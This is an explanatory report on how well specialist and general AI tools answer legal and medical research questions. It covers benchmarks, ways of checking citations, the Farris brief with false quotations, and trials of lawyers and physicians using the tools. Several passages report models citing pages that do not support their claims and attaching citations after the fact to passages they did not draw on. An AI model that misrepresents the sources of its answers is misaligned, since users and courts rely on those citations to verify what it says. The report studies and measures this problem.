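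ChatGPT had better sources than the specialist tools only on questions that needed the newest information. One such question asked how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial assistance. The reference answer listed three, including Colorado, whose law was due to lapse on 1 July 2025. ChatGPT correctly named the two states whose laws were still in force when it answered. None of the specialist tools mentioned Colorado. But ChatGPT cited an article rather than a statute, and a lawyer could not cite that article in a brief. Web search also did not always give ChatGPT current information. When asked for the 2025–26 limits on campaign contributions, it suggested looking at the Federal Election Commission's website, while all three specialist tools answered correctly.

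ChatGPT also coped best with questions involving the law of more than one jurisdiction. On average, participants scored 14 points lower on these questions than on the others, but ChatGPT scored about the same on both. Only 14 questions were of this kind, so one or two odd results could have produced much of the difference.

Vals made the task easier than real research by telling every participant where to look, with instructions such as "Search California primary law". It also allowed no follow-up questions, which hurt the AI products on a question about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed "broker". The lawyers recognized it as a securities question and got full marks. The AI products treated it as a property question or missed the right section of the California code, and their scores ranged from 3% to 80%.

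The bigger weakness is that three large legal research companies are missing from the results. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in, and vLex withdrew before publication, according to LawSites' *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Vals let every vendor see its position and withdraw, which probably makes the remaining products look better than they are. Vals also has a customer relationship with at least one participant, although the blind grading limits how much that could have affected the scores. The report is therefore good evidence that ChatGPT could match three smaller specialist tools on accuracy in mid-2025, but it doesn't show how ChatGPT compared with Westlaw or Lexis.

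### Fifty states at once

Vals included one question that required a survey of all 50 states. Every participant struggled with it, and Vals suggested that a feature designed for such surveys should do much better. Westlaw and Lexis both sell such a feature. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested both features on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance. The correct answers came from tables that lawyers at the US Department of Labor take more than six months to compile.

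| System | Accuracy | Share of its "yes" answers that were right | Share of true "yes" cases it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "yes" | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| Ordinary RAG with a general model | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |

Both commercial tools did worse than an ordinary RAG system that researchers had built around a general model for an earlier study. Westlaw's tool mostly made errors of commission, reporting that a law existed when it didn't. When asked which states may recover food stamp debts by deducting them from unemployment benefits, it included Alaska and cited provisions on food stamp recovery and child support, neither of which gives the state that power. Someone relying on the answer might accept a deduction that the state had no authority to make. Lexis+ AI mostly made errors of omission,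 missing 71% of the laws it should have found.

STARA, the best system, is also a specialist tool. It reads statutes together with their definitions and cross-references, and takes about 3.3 hours to survey 50 states for one question, whereas vendors of the commercial products advertise results in minutes. STARA had an advantage on this benchmark because some of the paper's authors helped build it and the team wrote keyword filters to suit the questions. However, of the 181 laws it reported that were missing from the government's tables, and so looked like false alarms, 135 were real. With those corrections, its accuracy was 92%.

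The team did not recheck every answer from the commercial tools. In a sample of three questions, 5 of the 47 apparent false alarms from Westlaw's tool were right, as were 3 of the 8 from Lexis+ AI. A full correction would therefore raise Westlaw's score only slightly, and it could lower Lexis+ AI's, since some of its "no" answers would then be marked wrong.

The products' limits explain some of this. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut most of the background the other systems received. Lexis+ AI took the full text but appeared to favor speed over completeness. When the researchers asked it about three states at a time, half of its answers to a set of 24 questions changed, and its accuracy on the set rose from 66% to 83%. A lawyer using Lexis+ AI would do better to ask about a few states at a time.

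### What web search changed

In the Stanford study, GPT-4 had to recall cases from memory. Web search removes the main cause of invented cases by letting a model look them up, at least when the judgments are free online.

Search may explain the change from GPT-4's 43% hallucination rate in 2024 to ChatGPT's tie with specialist tools in 2025, but the later test also used a newer model, different specialist tools, and questions that came with directions. There is some evidence that a newer model alone would not have been enough. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a study of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall steadily. GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

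Even with web search, ChatGPT tended to rely on general web pages when a statute or judgment was available. Tara Waters, who led the Vals project, had expected it to do well on citations, but it did poorly. Vals thought that Deep Research, a mode that searches in many steps, might narrow the gap. More searching should help with statutes, which governments publish, but it will help less with telling whether a case is still good law, which takes a tool like KeyCite.

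*Introducing BigLaw bench* describes a set of research problems in American case law, released by Harvey in 2026, that leading models could not solve even with web search. Harvey selected the problems because models failed them, so the set does not show how often lawyers meet such problems. Harvey also sells a product that is meant to do better on them.

### Legal training and newer general models

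Other tests from 2026 compare models trained on law with general ones, and their results resemble those in medicine. *LexRubric* (2026) tests models on open-ended legal tasks in Chinese. General frontier models did better than most of the legal models, many of which were older. LegalOne-8B, a small legal model, was the exception, scoring 65.14% and beating several general models. Most strong models also did better on exam questions than on consultations, where the client's story is long and untidy and the model has to work out what the person needs. This gap is a warning for members of the public, whose questions are much more like consultations.

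The software around the model matters as well. *LexAgentHallu* (2026) tested several general models with the same set of legal tools in different agent frameworks, the programs that decide when a model plans, searches or answers. On one of the benchmark's measures of hallucination, where lower is better, GPT-5.4 scored 0.462 in a framework called LawThinker and 0.666 in another. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.931 in LawThinker, so changing the model made a larger difference than changing the framework.

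The best general models are still far from fully reliable on legal questions. Vals AI's *Immigration Bench* (2026) has 262 expert-written questions on US immigration law. On 28 October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first with 75.44%, taking more than seven minutes and costing $2.11 per question. The benchmark ranks models, not legal research products, so we don't know whether a specialist tool would beat that score. Hron and Schwarz report that Thomson Reuters' legal model was competitive with Claude Opus 4.8 and ahead of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on a range of legal and general benchmarks, but these are a vendor's results for its own product.

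### Products that nobody outside has compared

Legal research tools and general models have become harder to tell apart. Claude for Legal, which Anthropic launched in May 2026, connects Claude to Westlaw, Practical Law, CoCounsel and Harvey, according to Activant Capital's *Legal AI* (2026). Ambrogi (2026), in *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal*, counts Microsoft as the fourth major AI company in five months to build a legal version of its product. LexisNexis made its legal tool more like a general assistant in late October by putting its legal content, news, court dockets, a firm's own documents and a verification feature behind a single prompt box, according to The Legal Wire's *What’s behind the Lexis+ with Protégé expansion* (2026).

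None of the outside tests above covers these versions. The nearest substitute is Thomson Reuters' in-house testing, described earlier, but the company chose the questions and sells the database.

Restricted access makes legal research tools harder to test. At the time of the Stanford study, LexisNexis's terms of service prohibited automated queries, so the researchers pasted in every question by hand. Vals tests a product only with its maker's consent. By contrast, the Singapore Academy of Law chose to have its specialist tool, LawNet AI, tested by an outside company, Resaro. Resaro's *Grounding Legal Research* reports that correctness alone was not enough to judge the tool, so the testers also had to assess whether answers were complete, whether they were faithful to the retrieved text and whether the citations supported them.

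## Checking whether citations support the answer

A citation can pass one check and fail another. The source may not exist, may lack the words quoted from it, or may contain them without supporting the claim. It may support the claim but be out of date or come from someone with no authority on the subject. Even a current, authoritative source that supports the claim may have played no part in the answer, if the model wrote from memory and added the citation afterwards. Software can test for each of these faults, but each requires a different method.

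| Question | Usual automatic check | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Look up its number or web address | A real source on another subject |
| Does it contain the quoted words? | Search its text | A real quotation out of context |
| Does it support the claim? | Have a language model compare the two | A misreading that the checker shares |
| Is it current and authoritative? | Consult dates, warning flags and approved lists | An old page that nobody has flagged |
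| Did the answer depend on it? | Alter the documents and run the question again | Reliance on memory that the alteration doesn't expose |

### A brief with real cases and false quotations

In April 2026 a US federal appeals court dealt with a brief that would have passed the first of these checks and failed the next two. John Farris had pleaded guilty in a drug trafficking case, and the trial judge had applied a sentencing enhancement for his leadership role. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, appealed. According to the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), Howe had a staff member upload trial court documents to Westlaw's CoCounsel, which produced a first draft of the brief. Howe then spent six hours working on the draft, and he used the same process for a reply brief.

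The judges became suspicious because the main brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". The file's metadata also listed "CoCounsel" as the author, according to Law360's *6th Circ. Axes Atty For 'Inexcusable' AI 'Transgressions'*. The judges then found three quotations that did not appear in the cited sources. The brief credited one to the official commentary on the federal sentencing guidelines and the others to two earlier Sixth Circuit decisions, *Washington* and *Anthony*. All three sources are real. The judges searched other relevant authorities for similar wording and found none, so the errors did not look like mixed-up citations.

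The brief also misdescribed both decisions. It said the court had reversed an enhancement in *Washington*, when the court had upheld it. In *Anthony* the court did vacate an enhancement, but over a question of counting that was irrelevant to Farris's appeal. The brief quoted the court as finding no evidence that the defendant in *Anthony* had directed or supervised anyone, although that defendant had conceded doing so. A text search would have shown that the quotations were not in the decisions, but only reading *Washington* would have shown that the court upheld the enhancement.

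Howe conceded that AI had generated the false quotations and that he had not adequately verified the draft. The court accepted this and did not examine how CoCounsel had produced the text, so we can't tell from the opinion whether the search, the model or the instructions failed. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites the case as an example of hallucination by a legal research system that uses RAG. That is a fair reading of Howe's concession, but the court's own findings concern the lawyer, not the system. The Sixth Circuit held that lawyers must verify citations whatever tool they use, and that leaving staff to supervise the AI's work did not meet that duty. It refused to pay Howe for the appeal, referred him for possible discipline and removed him from the case, so Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to file new briefs.

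### Looking up the source

When a source has a unique number, its existence is the easiest thing to check. Every paper in PubMed, the main index of medical research, has one. In defending its choice of method, *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) puts a lookup by number at under ten seconds, compared with two to five minutes for a person to trace and check a reference that gives only an author and a year.

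Web addresses have to be checked more indirectly. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tried to load every address that ten general models and research agents had cited. When a page failed to load, they looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classed the address as stale if they found a copy and as hallucinated if they didn't. By this measure, the systems invented between 3% and 13% of their addresses. In a second test, three models answered experts' questions from 32 fields, and all three did relatively badly in medicine, where 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's addresses failed to load, compared with 7.1% of GPT-5.1's and 5.3% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Newer models have since replaced all three.

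The archive has gaps, so a real page that has disappeared can look invented. Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, but this error would push the rates up. Many sites also block automated visitors. In the second test, between 7% and 17% of each model's addresses returned a blocking message, mostly from academic publishers, and the researchers did not count these as failures. A spot check with a real browser suggested that nearly all of those pages were live. Still, a simple link checker will often fail to give a clear answer about medical journals, the sources doctors most need to check.

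Invented links are fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues let three models use the lookup tool while writing, the share of links that failed to load dropped below 1% for each model (from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1). A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the tool but kept proposing links the tool had already flagged.

Looking up a citation can also mislead if the database contains errors. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge sanctioned lawyers for citing invented cases and, as a warning, attached one of the fake cases to the opinion. According to the UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis both loaded the fake case's full text, with links to the other fake cases it cited, and took a few days to remove it. Both now put a notice on opinions that discuss such citations. Both have also occasionally linked a fake case to the real case with the same citation number, so the link works but opens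 the wrong decision.

A program can easily check a quotation by searching the source for the words, as long as it allows for line breaks and for the brackets and omissions that lawyers constantly use. But a match doesn't prove that the source supports the answer, because judges often quote an argument before rejecting it. Most AI answers also paraphrase their sources, so there is no exact wording to search for.

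### Comparing the claim with the passage

Checking whether a source supports a paraphrase requires reading both, so researchers usually give the task to another language model. The best-known system of this kind in medicine is SourceCheckup. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps in an early version. GPT-4 first splits an answer into separate statements, so a sentence that gives the rate of a disease in men and in women becomes two. The software then downloads every page the answer cites, and GPT-4 checks each statement against each page. A statement counts as supported if at least one page supports it.

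The checking model has to judge each claim by the cited evidence alone. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) instructs the model to reject a claim that the evidence doesn't address, "even if you believe the claim is true", and to check numbers, units and qualifiers too. A citation check can therefore reject a true statement that the source doesn't address, or pass a false one that repeats an error in the source.

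*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the published version of SourceCheckup, covered seven models, 800 medical questions and about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Between 50% and 90% of the models' answers were not fully supported by their own citations. Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

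The second figure is a strict measure. If each statement independently has a 95% chance of being supported, only about 60% of ten-statement answers will be fully supported (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). But SourceCheckup is lenient about sources, because it passes a statement if any page cited in the answer supports it, even when the citation beside the statement is to a different page. In the early version, GPT-4's verdicts on 284 pairs matched the majority view of three doctors 88% of the time, which was higher than the doctors' average agreement with one another. That is accurate enough to show that a large share of statements lacked support, but not to settle a dispute about a single sentence.

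Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) found that newer models had much the same gap between providing links and supporting claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, they gave 14 models a web search tool and had them write cited reports on research questions. They checked whether each link worked, then had a language model judge whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim.

| Model | Link worked | Page was relevant | Page supported the claim |
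|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Physicians in the *Nature Medicine* study rated GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro above OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The two results come from different tasks, but together they suggest that a model can write answers that experts like and still cite poorly.

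The name of the paper's last measure, "factual accuracy", is misleading because a claim also fails when the page doesn't mention it or the judge is unsure. The software also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some it may not have been meant to support. The true rate of misleading citations is therefore probably lower than it appears from the table. The differences between models are more informative, since the same rules applied to all of them.

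More searching made the citations worse. When GPT-5.4 could make only two tool calls, 78.6% of its citations supported their claims. That fell to 45.9% with ten calls and 16.7% with 150. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell less, from 80.0% to 57.9%. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant, so a reader who only glanced at them would not have noticed the problem. Onweller and colleagues think that the models mix up which fact came from which page. If so, Vals AI's suggestion that a deep research mode might fix ChatGPT's legal citations looks doubtful, although a mode that finds better sources could still help on balance.

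Audits of this kind would be more useful if they separated pages that don't address a claim from pages that contradict it. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) labels medical evidence as supporting a claim, conflicting with it, insufficient to decide it, or out of scope. The distinction can change the result enormously. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, a model checked 200 citations from an experimental tool for rare diseases, and only 1.0% of the cited abstracts explicitly contradicted the claim. That result looks far better than Onweller's figures, but it is much easier for a citation to avoid contradicting a claim than to support it.

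SourceCheckup and the 2026 web audits tested general models. Onweller and colleagues explicitly excluded systems that answer from a private collection of documents, as many specialist tools do. The Stanford study, which counted an unsupported citation as a hallucination, is still the closest thing to a citation audit of commercial specialist tools.

### Judging the source itself

A cited page can support a claim and still be a bad reason to believe it. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, argues that a source must also suit the user's situation and what the user intends to do. Whether it does depends on the study's type and date, the patients it covered and the institution behind it. Software can read a date or match a website against an approved list, but deciding whether a trial in young men applies to an elderly woman is much harder to automate.

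Evidence from several papers can also be weaker than it looks, because a single clinical trial may produce many articles that are not independent confirmations. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* finds that language models give too much credit to articles from the same trial, even when they recognise the connection.

*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison of a curated corpus with the open web. Before Iceland's referendum on resuming talks to join the European Union, the researchers tested a public information service run by the University of Iceland. Google's Gemini models answered 287 questions twice, once from the service's archive of expert-written articles and once by searching the web. Five experts scored the answers and flagged any cited source they considered unfit.

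The experts flagged at least one source in 35% of the web answers they reviewed, nearly always because it was untrustworthy or irrelevant. They flagged archive sources far less often, and only for being out of date. This supports the makers' argument about vetted sources. But the archive dated from 2011 to 2013, so it often had nothing on recent events, and the model then output a notice of the gap instead of an answer. Web search produced answers to many more of the questions.

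An instruction cannot easily give a general assistant the same protection. The web version already had a list of trusted sites in its prompt, but Einarsson and colleagues found that the list raised the share of citations to those sites only from 12% to 21%. Asking for sources doesn't do much either. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, added "List your Sources" to its questions. ChatGPT's average rose from 27.3 to 37.2 citations, while Perplexity and Google's AI Overview barely changed. Across the three, the share of citations to government and other public bodies rose by only 2.1 percentage points, and the share to academic journals by 0.8.

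Readers also can't judge an answer's sources by how well it is written. In the Icelandic test, fluent web answers that stuck to the question were no more likely to have sound sources than clumsy ones. OpenEvidence received high marks for source quality in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, but most of the physicians in that study saw no citations, so those marks may reflect the writing rather than the sources.

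### Whether the source shaped the answer

Makers of specialist tools promise that the tools' answers come from the corpus. A correct citation doesn't prove this, because a model may generate an answer from its training and then cite a passage that seems to fit. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They call a citation faithful only if the passage supports the statement and also helped to cause it.

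Researchers tested whether Command R+, a model Cohere trained for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), cites the passages it drew on for its answer. The model answered questions from five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then copied a short phrase from its answer into a different passage and ran the question again. A model that cites what it drew on should ignore the added phrase. Command R+ cited the altered passage 12% of the time when the passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

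Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and a control the original lacked. In one case the model correctly said that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They then added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer and cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still there.

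To find out how much the planted words mattered, they subtracted the rate at which the model cited the passage without them:

effect = P(cites passage | words planted) − P(cites passage | no words planted)

For relevant passages the model had not cited before, the effect was between 9% and 15% on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia and 3% on a set based on other web pages. The control mattered most for passages the model had already cited for something else. The model still cited these somewhere in its answer 79–90% of the time after the planting, but it did so 100% of the time without planted words, so the high rate is not evidence that the planted words caused the citations. Wallat's 55% is for passages of this type and was measured without such a control, so it may be too high. The fall from 57% to around 14% for uncited passages doesn't show that citations have improved, because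 the two studies used different models and scoring rules.

Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful, but their experiment measures something slightly different: how easily a citation moves. The model may well have used the Ledger article the first time, and a citation that stays put may still have been added after the model settled on its answer. They also tested three versions of the model that developers had trained to search by rewarding correct answers, which cited no more faithfully than the original.

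For a doctor checking a dose, a correct citation may be enough, however the model arrived at it. Faithfulness matters more when the evidence changes. A tool that answers from memory may repeat last year's advice even after an editor adds the new guideline to the corpus. A more direct test would be to change the dose in a passage and see whether the answer changes too. Wallat and colleagues include a similar condition in their definition of faithfulness but did not test it. The company behind a specialist tool could run such a test, but outsiders can't because they can't edit its corpus.

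An answer can also rely on a source without citing it, which leaves the reader no link to follow even though the claim is well supported. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), which examines research agents, labels this as a separate error.

### What readers do with citations

Most people don't click on the sources cited in AI answers. Slashdot's *Google Users Are Less Likely To Click on Links* reports that the Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on a source in Google's AI summaries in just 1% of the visits where a summary appeared. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports a UK survey by Ipsos in which one in four ChatGPT users said that they click through to links. The two figures are compatible, because someone who clicks once a month can truthfully say that they click through.

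Many of those searches were presumably trivial. But people also rarely click when their task is to judge an answer. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to assess the accuracy of answers from nine assistants, without mentioning the references. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but the students hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. They were still mostly satisfied with the answers.

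Visible citations make people more trusting. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI search answers to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Reference links increased trust, and invalid or invented links increased it as much as valid ones. The effect was significant for three of the nine questions, including one on inflation policy, but not for those about vaccine schedules or healthcare. Participants who saw links also clicked more and spent longer on the answers, so the links prompted some people to look further. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, ran a much smaller study of Microsoft's Copilot, in which 20 participants found answers with citations more trustworthy but felt no need to check them.

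People who do check citations seem to benefit. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), participants trusted answers less when they checked more of the citations. Some of the citations were random, and participants who checked those trusted the answer no more than one with no citations. Sceptical people may check more, so this doesn't prove that checking made them wary. But in an earlier experiment, summarised in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people who verified the sources were better at telling when they could rely on an AI answer, although they still sometimes relied on it too much.

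Citation design probably also matters. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that open a small window showing the analysis behind a claim about data. People who had these citations rated correct claims as more accurate, and incorrect claims as less accurate, than people who got no explanation. For incorrect claims, the citations also worked better than showing the computer code, presumably because the window was easier to read. A medical or legal tool could similarly show the exact source passage beside each sentence, so that a reader could see, without opening a 20-page decision, that *Washington* upheld the enhancement.

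These experiments involved students, crowd workers and members of the public. Professionals have more reason to check, but some don't. US federal courts dealt with 367 cases of AI-related errors in filings in 2025 and more than 220 in the first three months of 2026, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*. A wider count cited by the UNC Law Library reached 1,058 US cases by June 2026, about 40% involving lawyers and the rest people representing themselves. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were sound, so an error rate can't be calculated from these counts. They also leave out false citations that no judge or opponent noticed.

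## Trials in which people use the tools

Most of the tests described so far scored what a tool wrote, so they can't show what a person would have done with the answer. A patient might ignore good advice, or a lawyer might file a false quotation. In Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work*, a member of the team behind the legal trial below argues that what matters is whether lawyers who use AI outperform comparable lawyers who don't.

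The earlier formula for expected harm counted a tool's errors and the chance that the user catches them. But a user can also fail to benefit from a right answer, by leaving out a symptom or by disregarding the advice. Let *e* be the share of questions the tool would get wrong with all the facts in front of it, *c* the chance that the user catches and corrects such an error, and *d* the chance that a right answer never makes it into the user's decision. The share of wrong decisions is then

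F = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)d

Suppose tool A gets 2% of questions wrong and tool B gets 6% wrong, and users catch half of the errors from either tool. If A's answers are so long that users miss the main point of 20% of the correct ones, compared with 10% for B, then A's users decide wrongly 20.6% of the time and B's users 12.4%. These figures are invented, but trials suggest that *d*, the rate at which users miss the main point of correct answers, can be very large.

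### Law students with two kinds of tool

The trial that comes closest to a direct test is in law. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned law students to work with a specialist tool, a general model or no AI. The specialist tool was Vincent AI, which searches the legal database of its maker, vLex, and supplies ready-made prompts for common tasks. The general model was OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers.

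The 127 students, from the universities of Minnesota and Michigan, each completed six tasks that the researchers had developed with working lawyers. They did two tasks with each tool and two without AI, according to Law Quadrangle (2025), Michigan's law school magazine. Three groups rotated through these conditions in different orders, so for each task, some students used one tool, some used the other and some used no AI. The tasks included an email to a client, a legal memo, a persuasive letter, a non-disclosure agreement and an analysis of a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit.

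Law professors graded the work from 1 to 7 on accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism, and the overall quality score was the average of the five. The students reported their own times. LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025) gives the results from the working paper:

| Compared with no AI | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
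| Quality (four of six tasks) | 8–15% higher | 10–28% higher |
| Time (five of six tasks) | 14–37% shorter | 12–28% shorter |
| Productivity, or quality per minute | 38–115% higher | 34–140% higher |
| Hallucinations in all submitted work | 3 | 11 |

The students produced 4 hallucinations when working without AI. The journal version gives a slightly narrower range of productivity gains, 50% to 130% on five of the six tasks. Neither tool improved the quality of the non-disclosure agreement.

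The general model did better on quality, but the quality score is a poor guide to safety because three of its five parts concern presentation. If a student's marks for organisation, clarity and professionalism all rose from 4 to 5 while accuracy and analysis stayed at 4, the average would rise by 15%, the top of Vincent AI's range, without the advice becoming any more correct. Something like this seems to have happened with Vincent AI, since most of the gains were in presentation and the evidence that either tool improved accuracy was mixed. The exception was o1-preview on the complaint, where the students had to analyse a single document they had been given. o1-preview also improved the depth of analysis in three of the six tasks, so its lead was not only in presentation.

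The hallucination counts favour the specialist tool. They are also more useful than the rates in the Stanford study of legal tools, because they cover the hallucinations that remained after students had a chance to check the work. But the counts are small. If each of the 14 hallucinations had been equally likely to come from either tool, a split at least as uneven as 3 to 11 would have occurred about 6% of the time. The difference between 3 with Vincent AI and 4 without AI is too small to be meaningful. vLex's press release *Ready for Primetime* (2025) nevertheless said that its tool hallucinated "even less than human researchers". The working-paper version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* more reasonably describes the two as roughly the same.

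The trial also can't show whether the legal database made the difference. According to the trial's public registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (AEA RCT Registry, 2024), the researchers wanted to measure what legal additions contribute to a language model. But Vincent AI ran on GPT-4o, an older kind of model than o1-preview, so the two arms differed in the base model as well as in the additions. A third arm with plain GPT-4o would have separated the two effects. The researchers registered the trial in December 2024, about seven weeks after it ended, so registration could not prevent them from choosing the outcomes afterwards.

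The study's funding is less of a concern, because two law firms and the two law schools paid for it, while OpenAI and vLex only gave the students free access. Schwarcz and colleagues suggested that a tool combining legal retrieval with a reasoning model might do better than either alone, and many specialist and general products now combine search with reasoning.

### Doctors who leave out good advice

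In the NOHARM benchmark, specialist tools made fewer severe errors than general models when each worked alone. Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised trial on the benchmark's 100 original cases, with 101 US physicians in internal medicine, family medicine, emergency medicine and general practice. Each physician wrote treatment plans for six cases, two in each of three arms. In the first arm, they could use the internet and medical reference works but no AI. In the second, they had a chat window connected to GPT-5.4. In the third, they could use any resource, including commercial medical tools. The researchers scored the 606 plans, 202 per arm, in the same way as the AI systems' answers.

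Plans in both arms with AI scored modestly higher than plans in the arm without it, but physicians with AI still scored below frontier models working alone. Physicians who actually used AI did much better than those who didn't. That comparison wasn't randomised, so the physicians who chose to use AI may have been more careful to begin with, or may have asked about different kinds of cases.

Physicians used the chat window in 222 cases, sending GPT-5.4 an average of only 1.8 messages per case. Sending more messages was not associated with a better plan. The conversations came from 72 of the 101 physicians, so the other 29 apparently never tried it.

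The transcripts show that much of the benefit was lost because the physicians' plans often omitted GPT-5.4 recommendations that the experts had rated appropriate. The physicians also thought of good steps that GPT-5.4 had missed. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the physicians had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans, even the bad ones, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians or GPT-5.4 had.

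The trial may overstate how much good advice would be lost in a real clinic, because the benchmark was strict in scoring steps that a plan only implied. But a more accurate tool would not help when a doctor reads a correct recommendation and doesn't act on it.

The second arm tested only a general model, and no arm assigned physicians to a specialist tool. Only the third arm bears on the choice between specialist and general tools, and physicians in that arm picked their own. In a post hoc analysis, only some of the tools were associated with better plans. Physicians could use several tools on one case, and those who picked a particular product may have differed in skill from the rest, so a high score among its users doesn't show that the product improved their plans.

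The claim that physicians chose OpenEvidence over all other chatbots combined also comes from the third arm. According to the company's press release, OpenEvidence accounted for 22.3% of responses, and ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other external AI for 19.8%. Out of 202 responses, that is 45 against 40. The comparison also seems to leave out the trial's own chat window, which ran GPT-5.4, a general model. The 72 physicians who used the window had only two cases each in the second arm, or 144 in total, so at least 78 of the 222 conversations must have taken place in the third arm, unless someone broke the rules by using it in the first. If so, physicians in the third arm used GPT-5.4 more often than OpenEvidence, though the chat window was the easiest tool to reach.

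### Trusting a wrong answer

The physicians in the NOHARM trial used too little of the advice, but trusting a tool too much is also dangerous. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested this with 46 physicians whose work includes assessing skin conditions. Each went through 16 questions with a language model that cited passages from its sources, which gave 736 paired decisions. The invitation did not mention that the model's answer or citations would be wrong on some questions. The model made the physicians more accurate overall but also led some of them to rely on it when it was wrong.

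The researchers left out 249 of the 2,207 questions because the model had cited more than five passages for each, and reading so many would have been a burden. The model was about as accurate on those questions (89.6%) as on the rest (86.4%). But a doctor using a real product will sometimes get a long list of sources, and is probably less likely to read all of it. The trial may therefore have made checking easier than it is in practice.

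The two findings are compatible, but they complicate the case for a tool that people trust. Visible citations tend to increase trust. If that leads users to adopt more of the right answers, *d* falls, but *c* may fall too because users look less hard for errors. Suppose a tool is wrong 5% of the time, and its users catch half of the errors and fail to use 20% of the right answers. They decide wrongly 21.5% of the time. If extra trust means they fail to use only 10% of the right answers but catch only 20% of the errors, wrong decisions fall to 13.5%. However, users now miss the tool's errors in 4% of cases instead of 2.5%. Whether that is safer depends on which mistakes are worse. A doctor who ignores the tool and misses a useful blood test usually makes a less serious mistake than one who believes it and gives a wrong dose.

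### Members of the public

A trial of general models found the largest gap between a tool's performance and that of its users. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 UK adults and gave each one or two of ten medical scenarios to act out at home. In one, a 20-year-old student develops a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that led to their choice. One group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines or their own knowledge. The other three groups each used one model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. Each group gave 600 responses.

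The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models and then searched the participants' conversations for any relevant condition the model had mentioned.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned in the conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
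| In the participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The participants using chatbots were worse at naming a relevant condition than the group without them, whose odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high. The chatbots made no significant difference to whether participants chose the right course of action. About 43% of all participants did, compared with an average of 56.3% for the models alone. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

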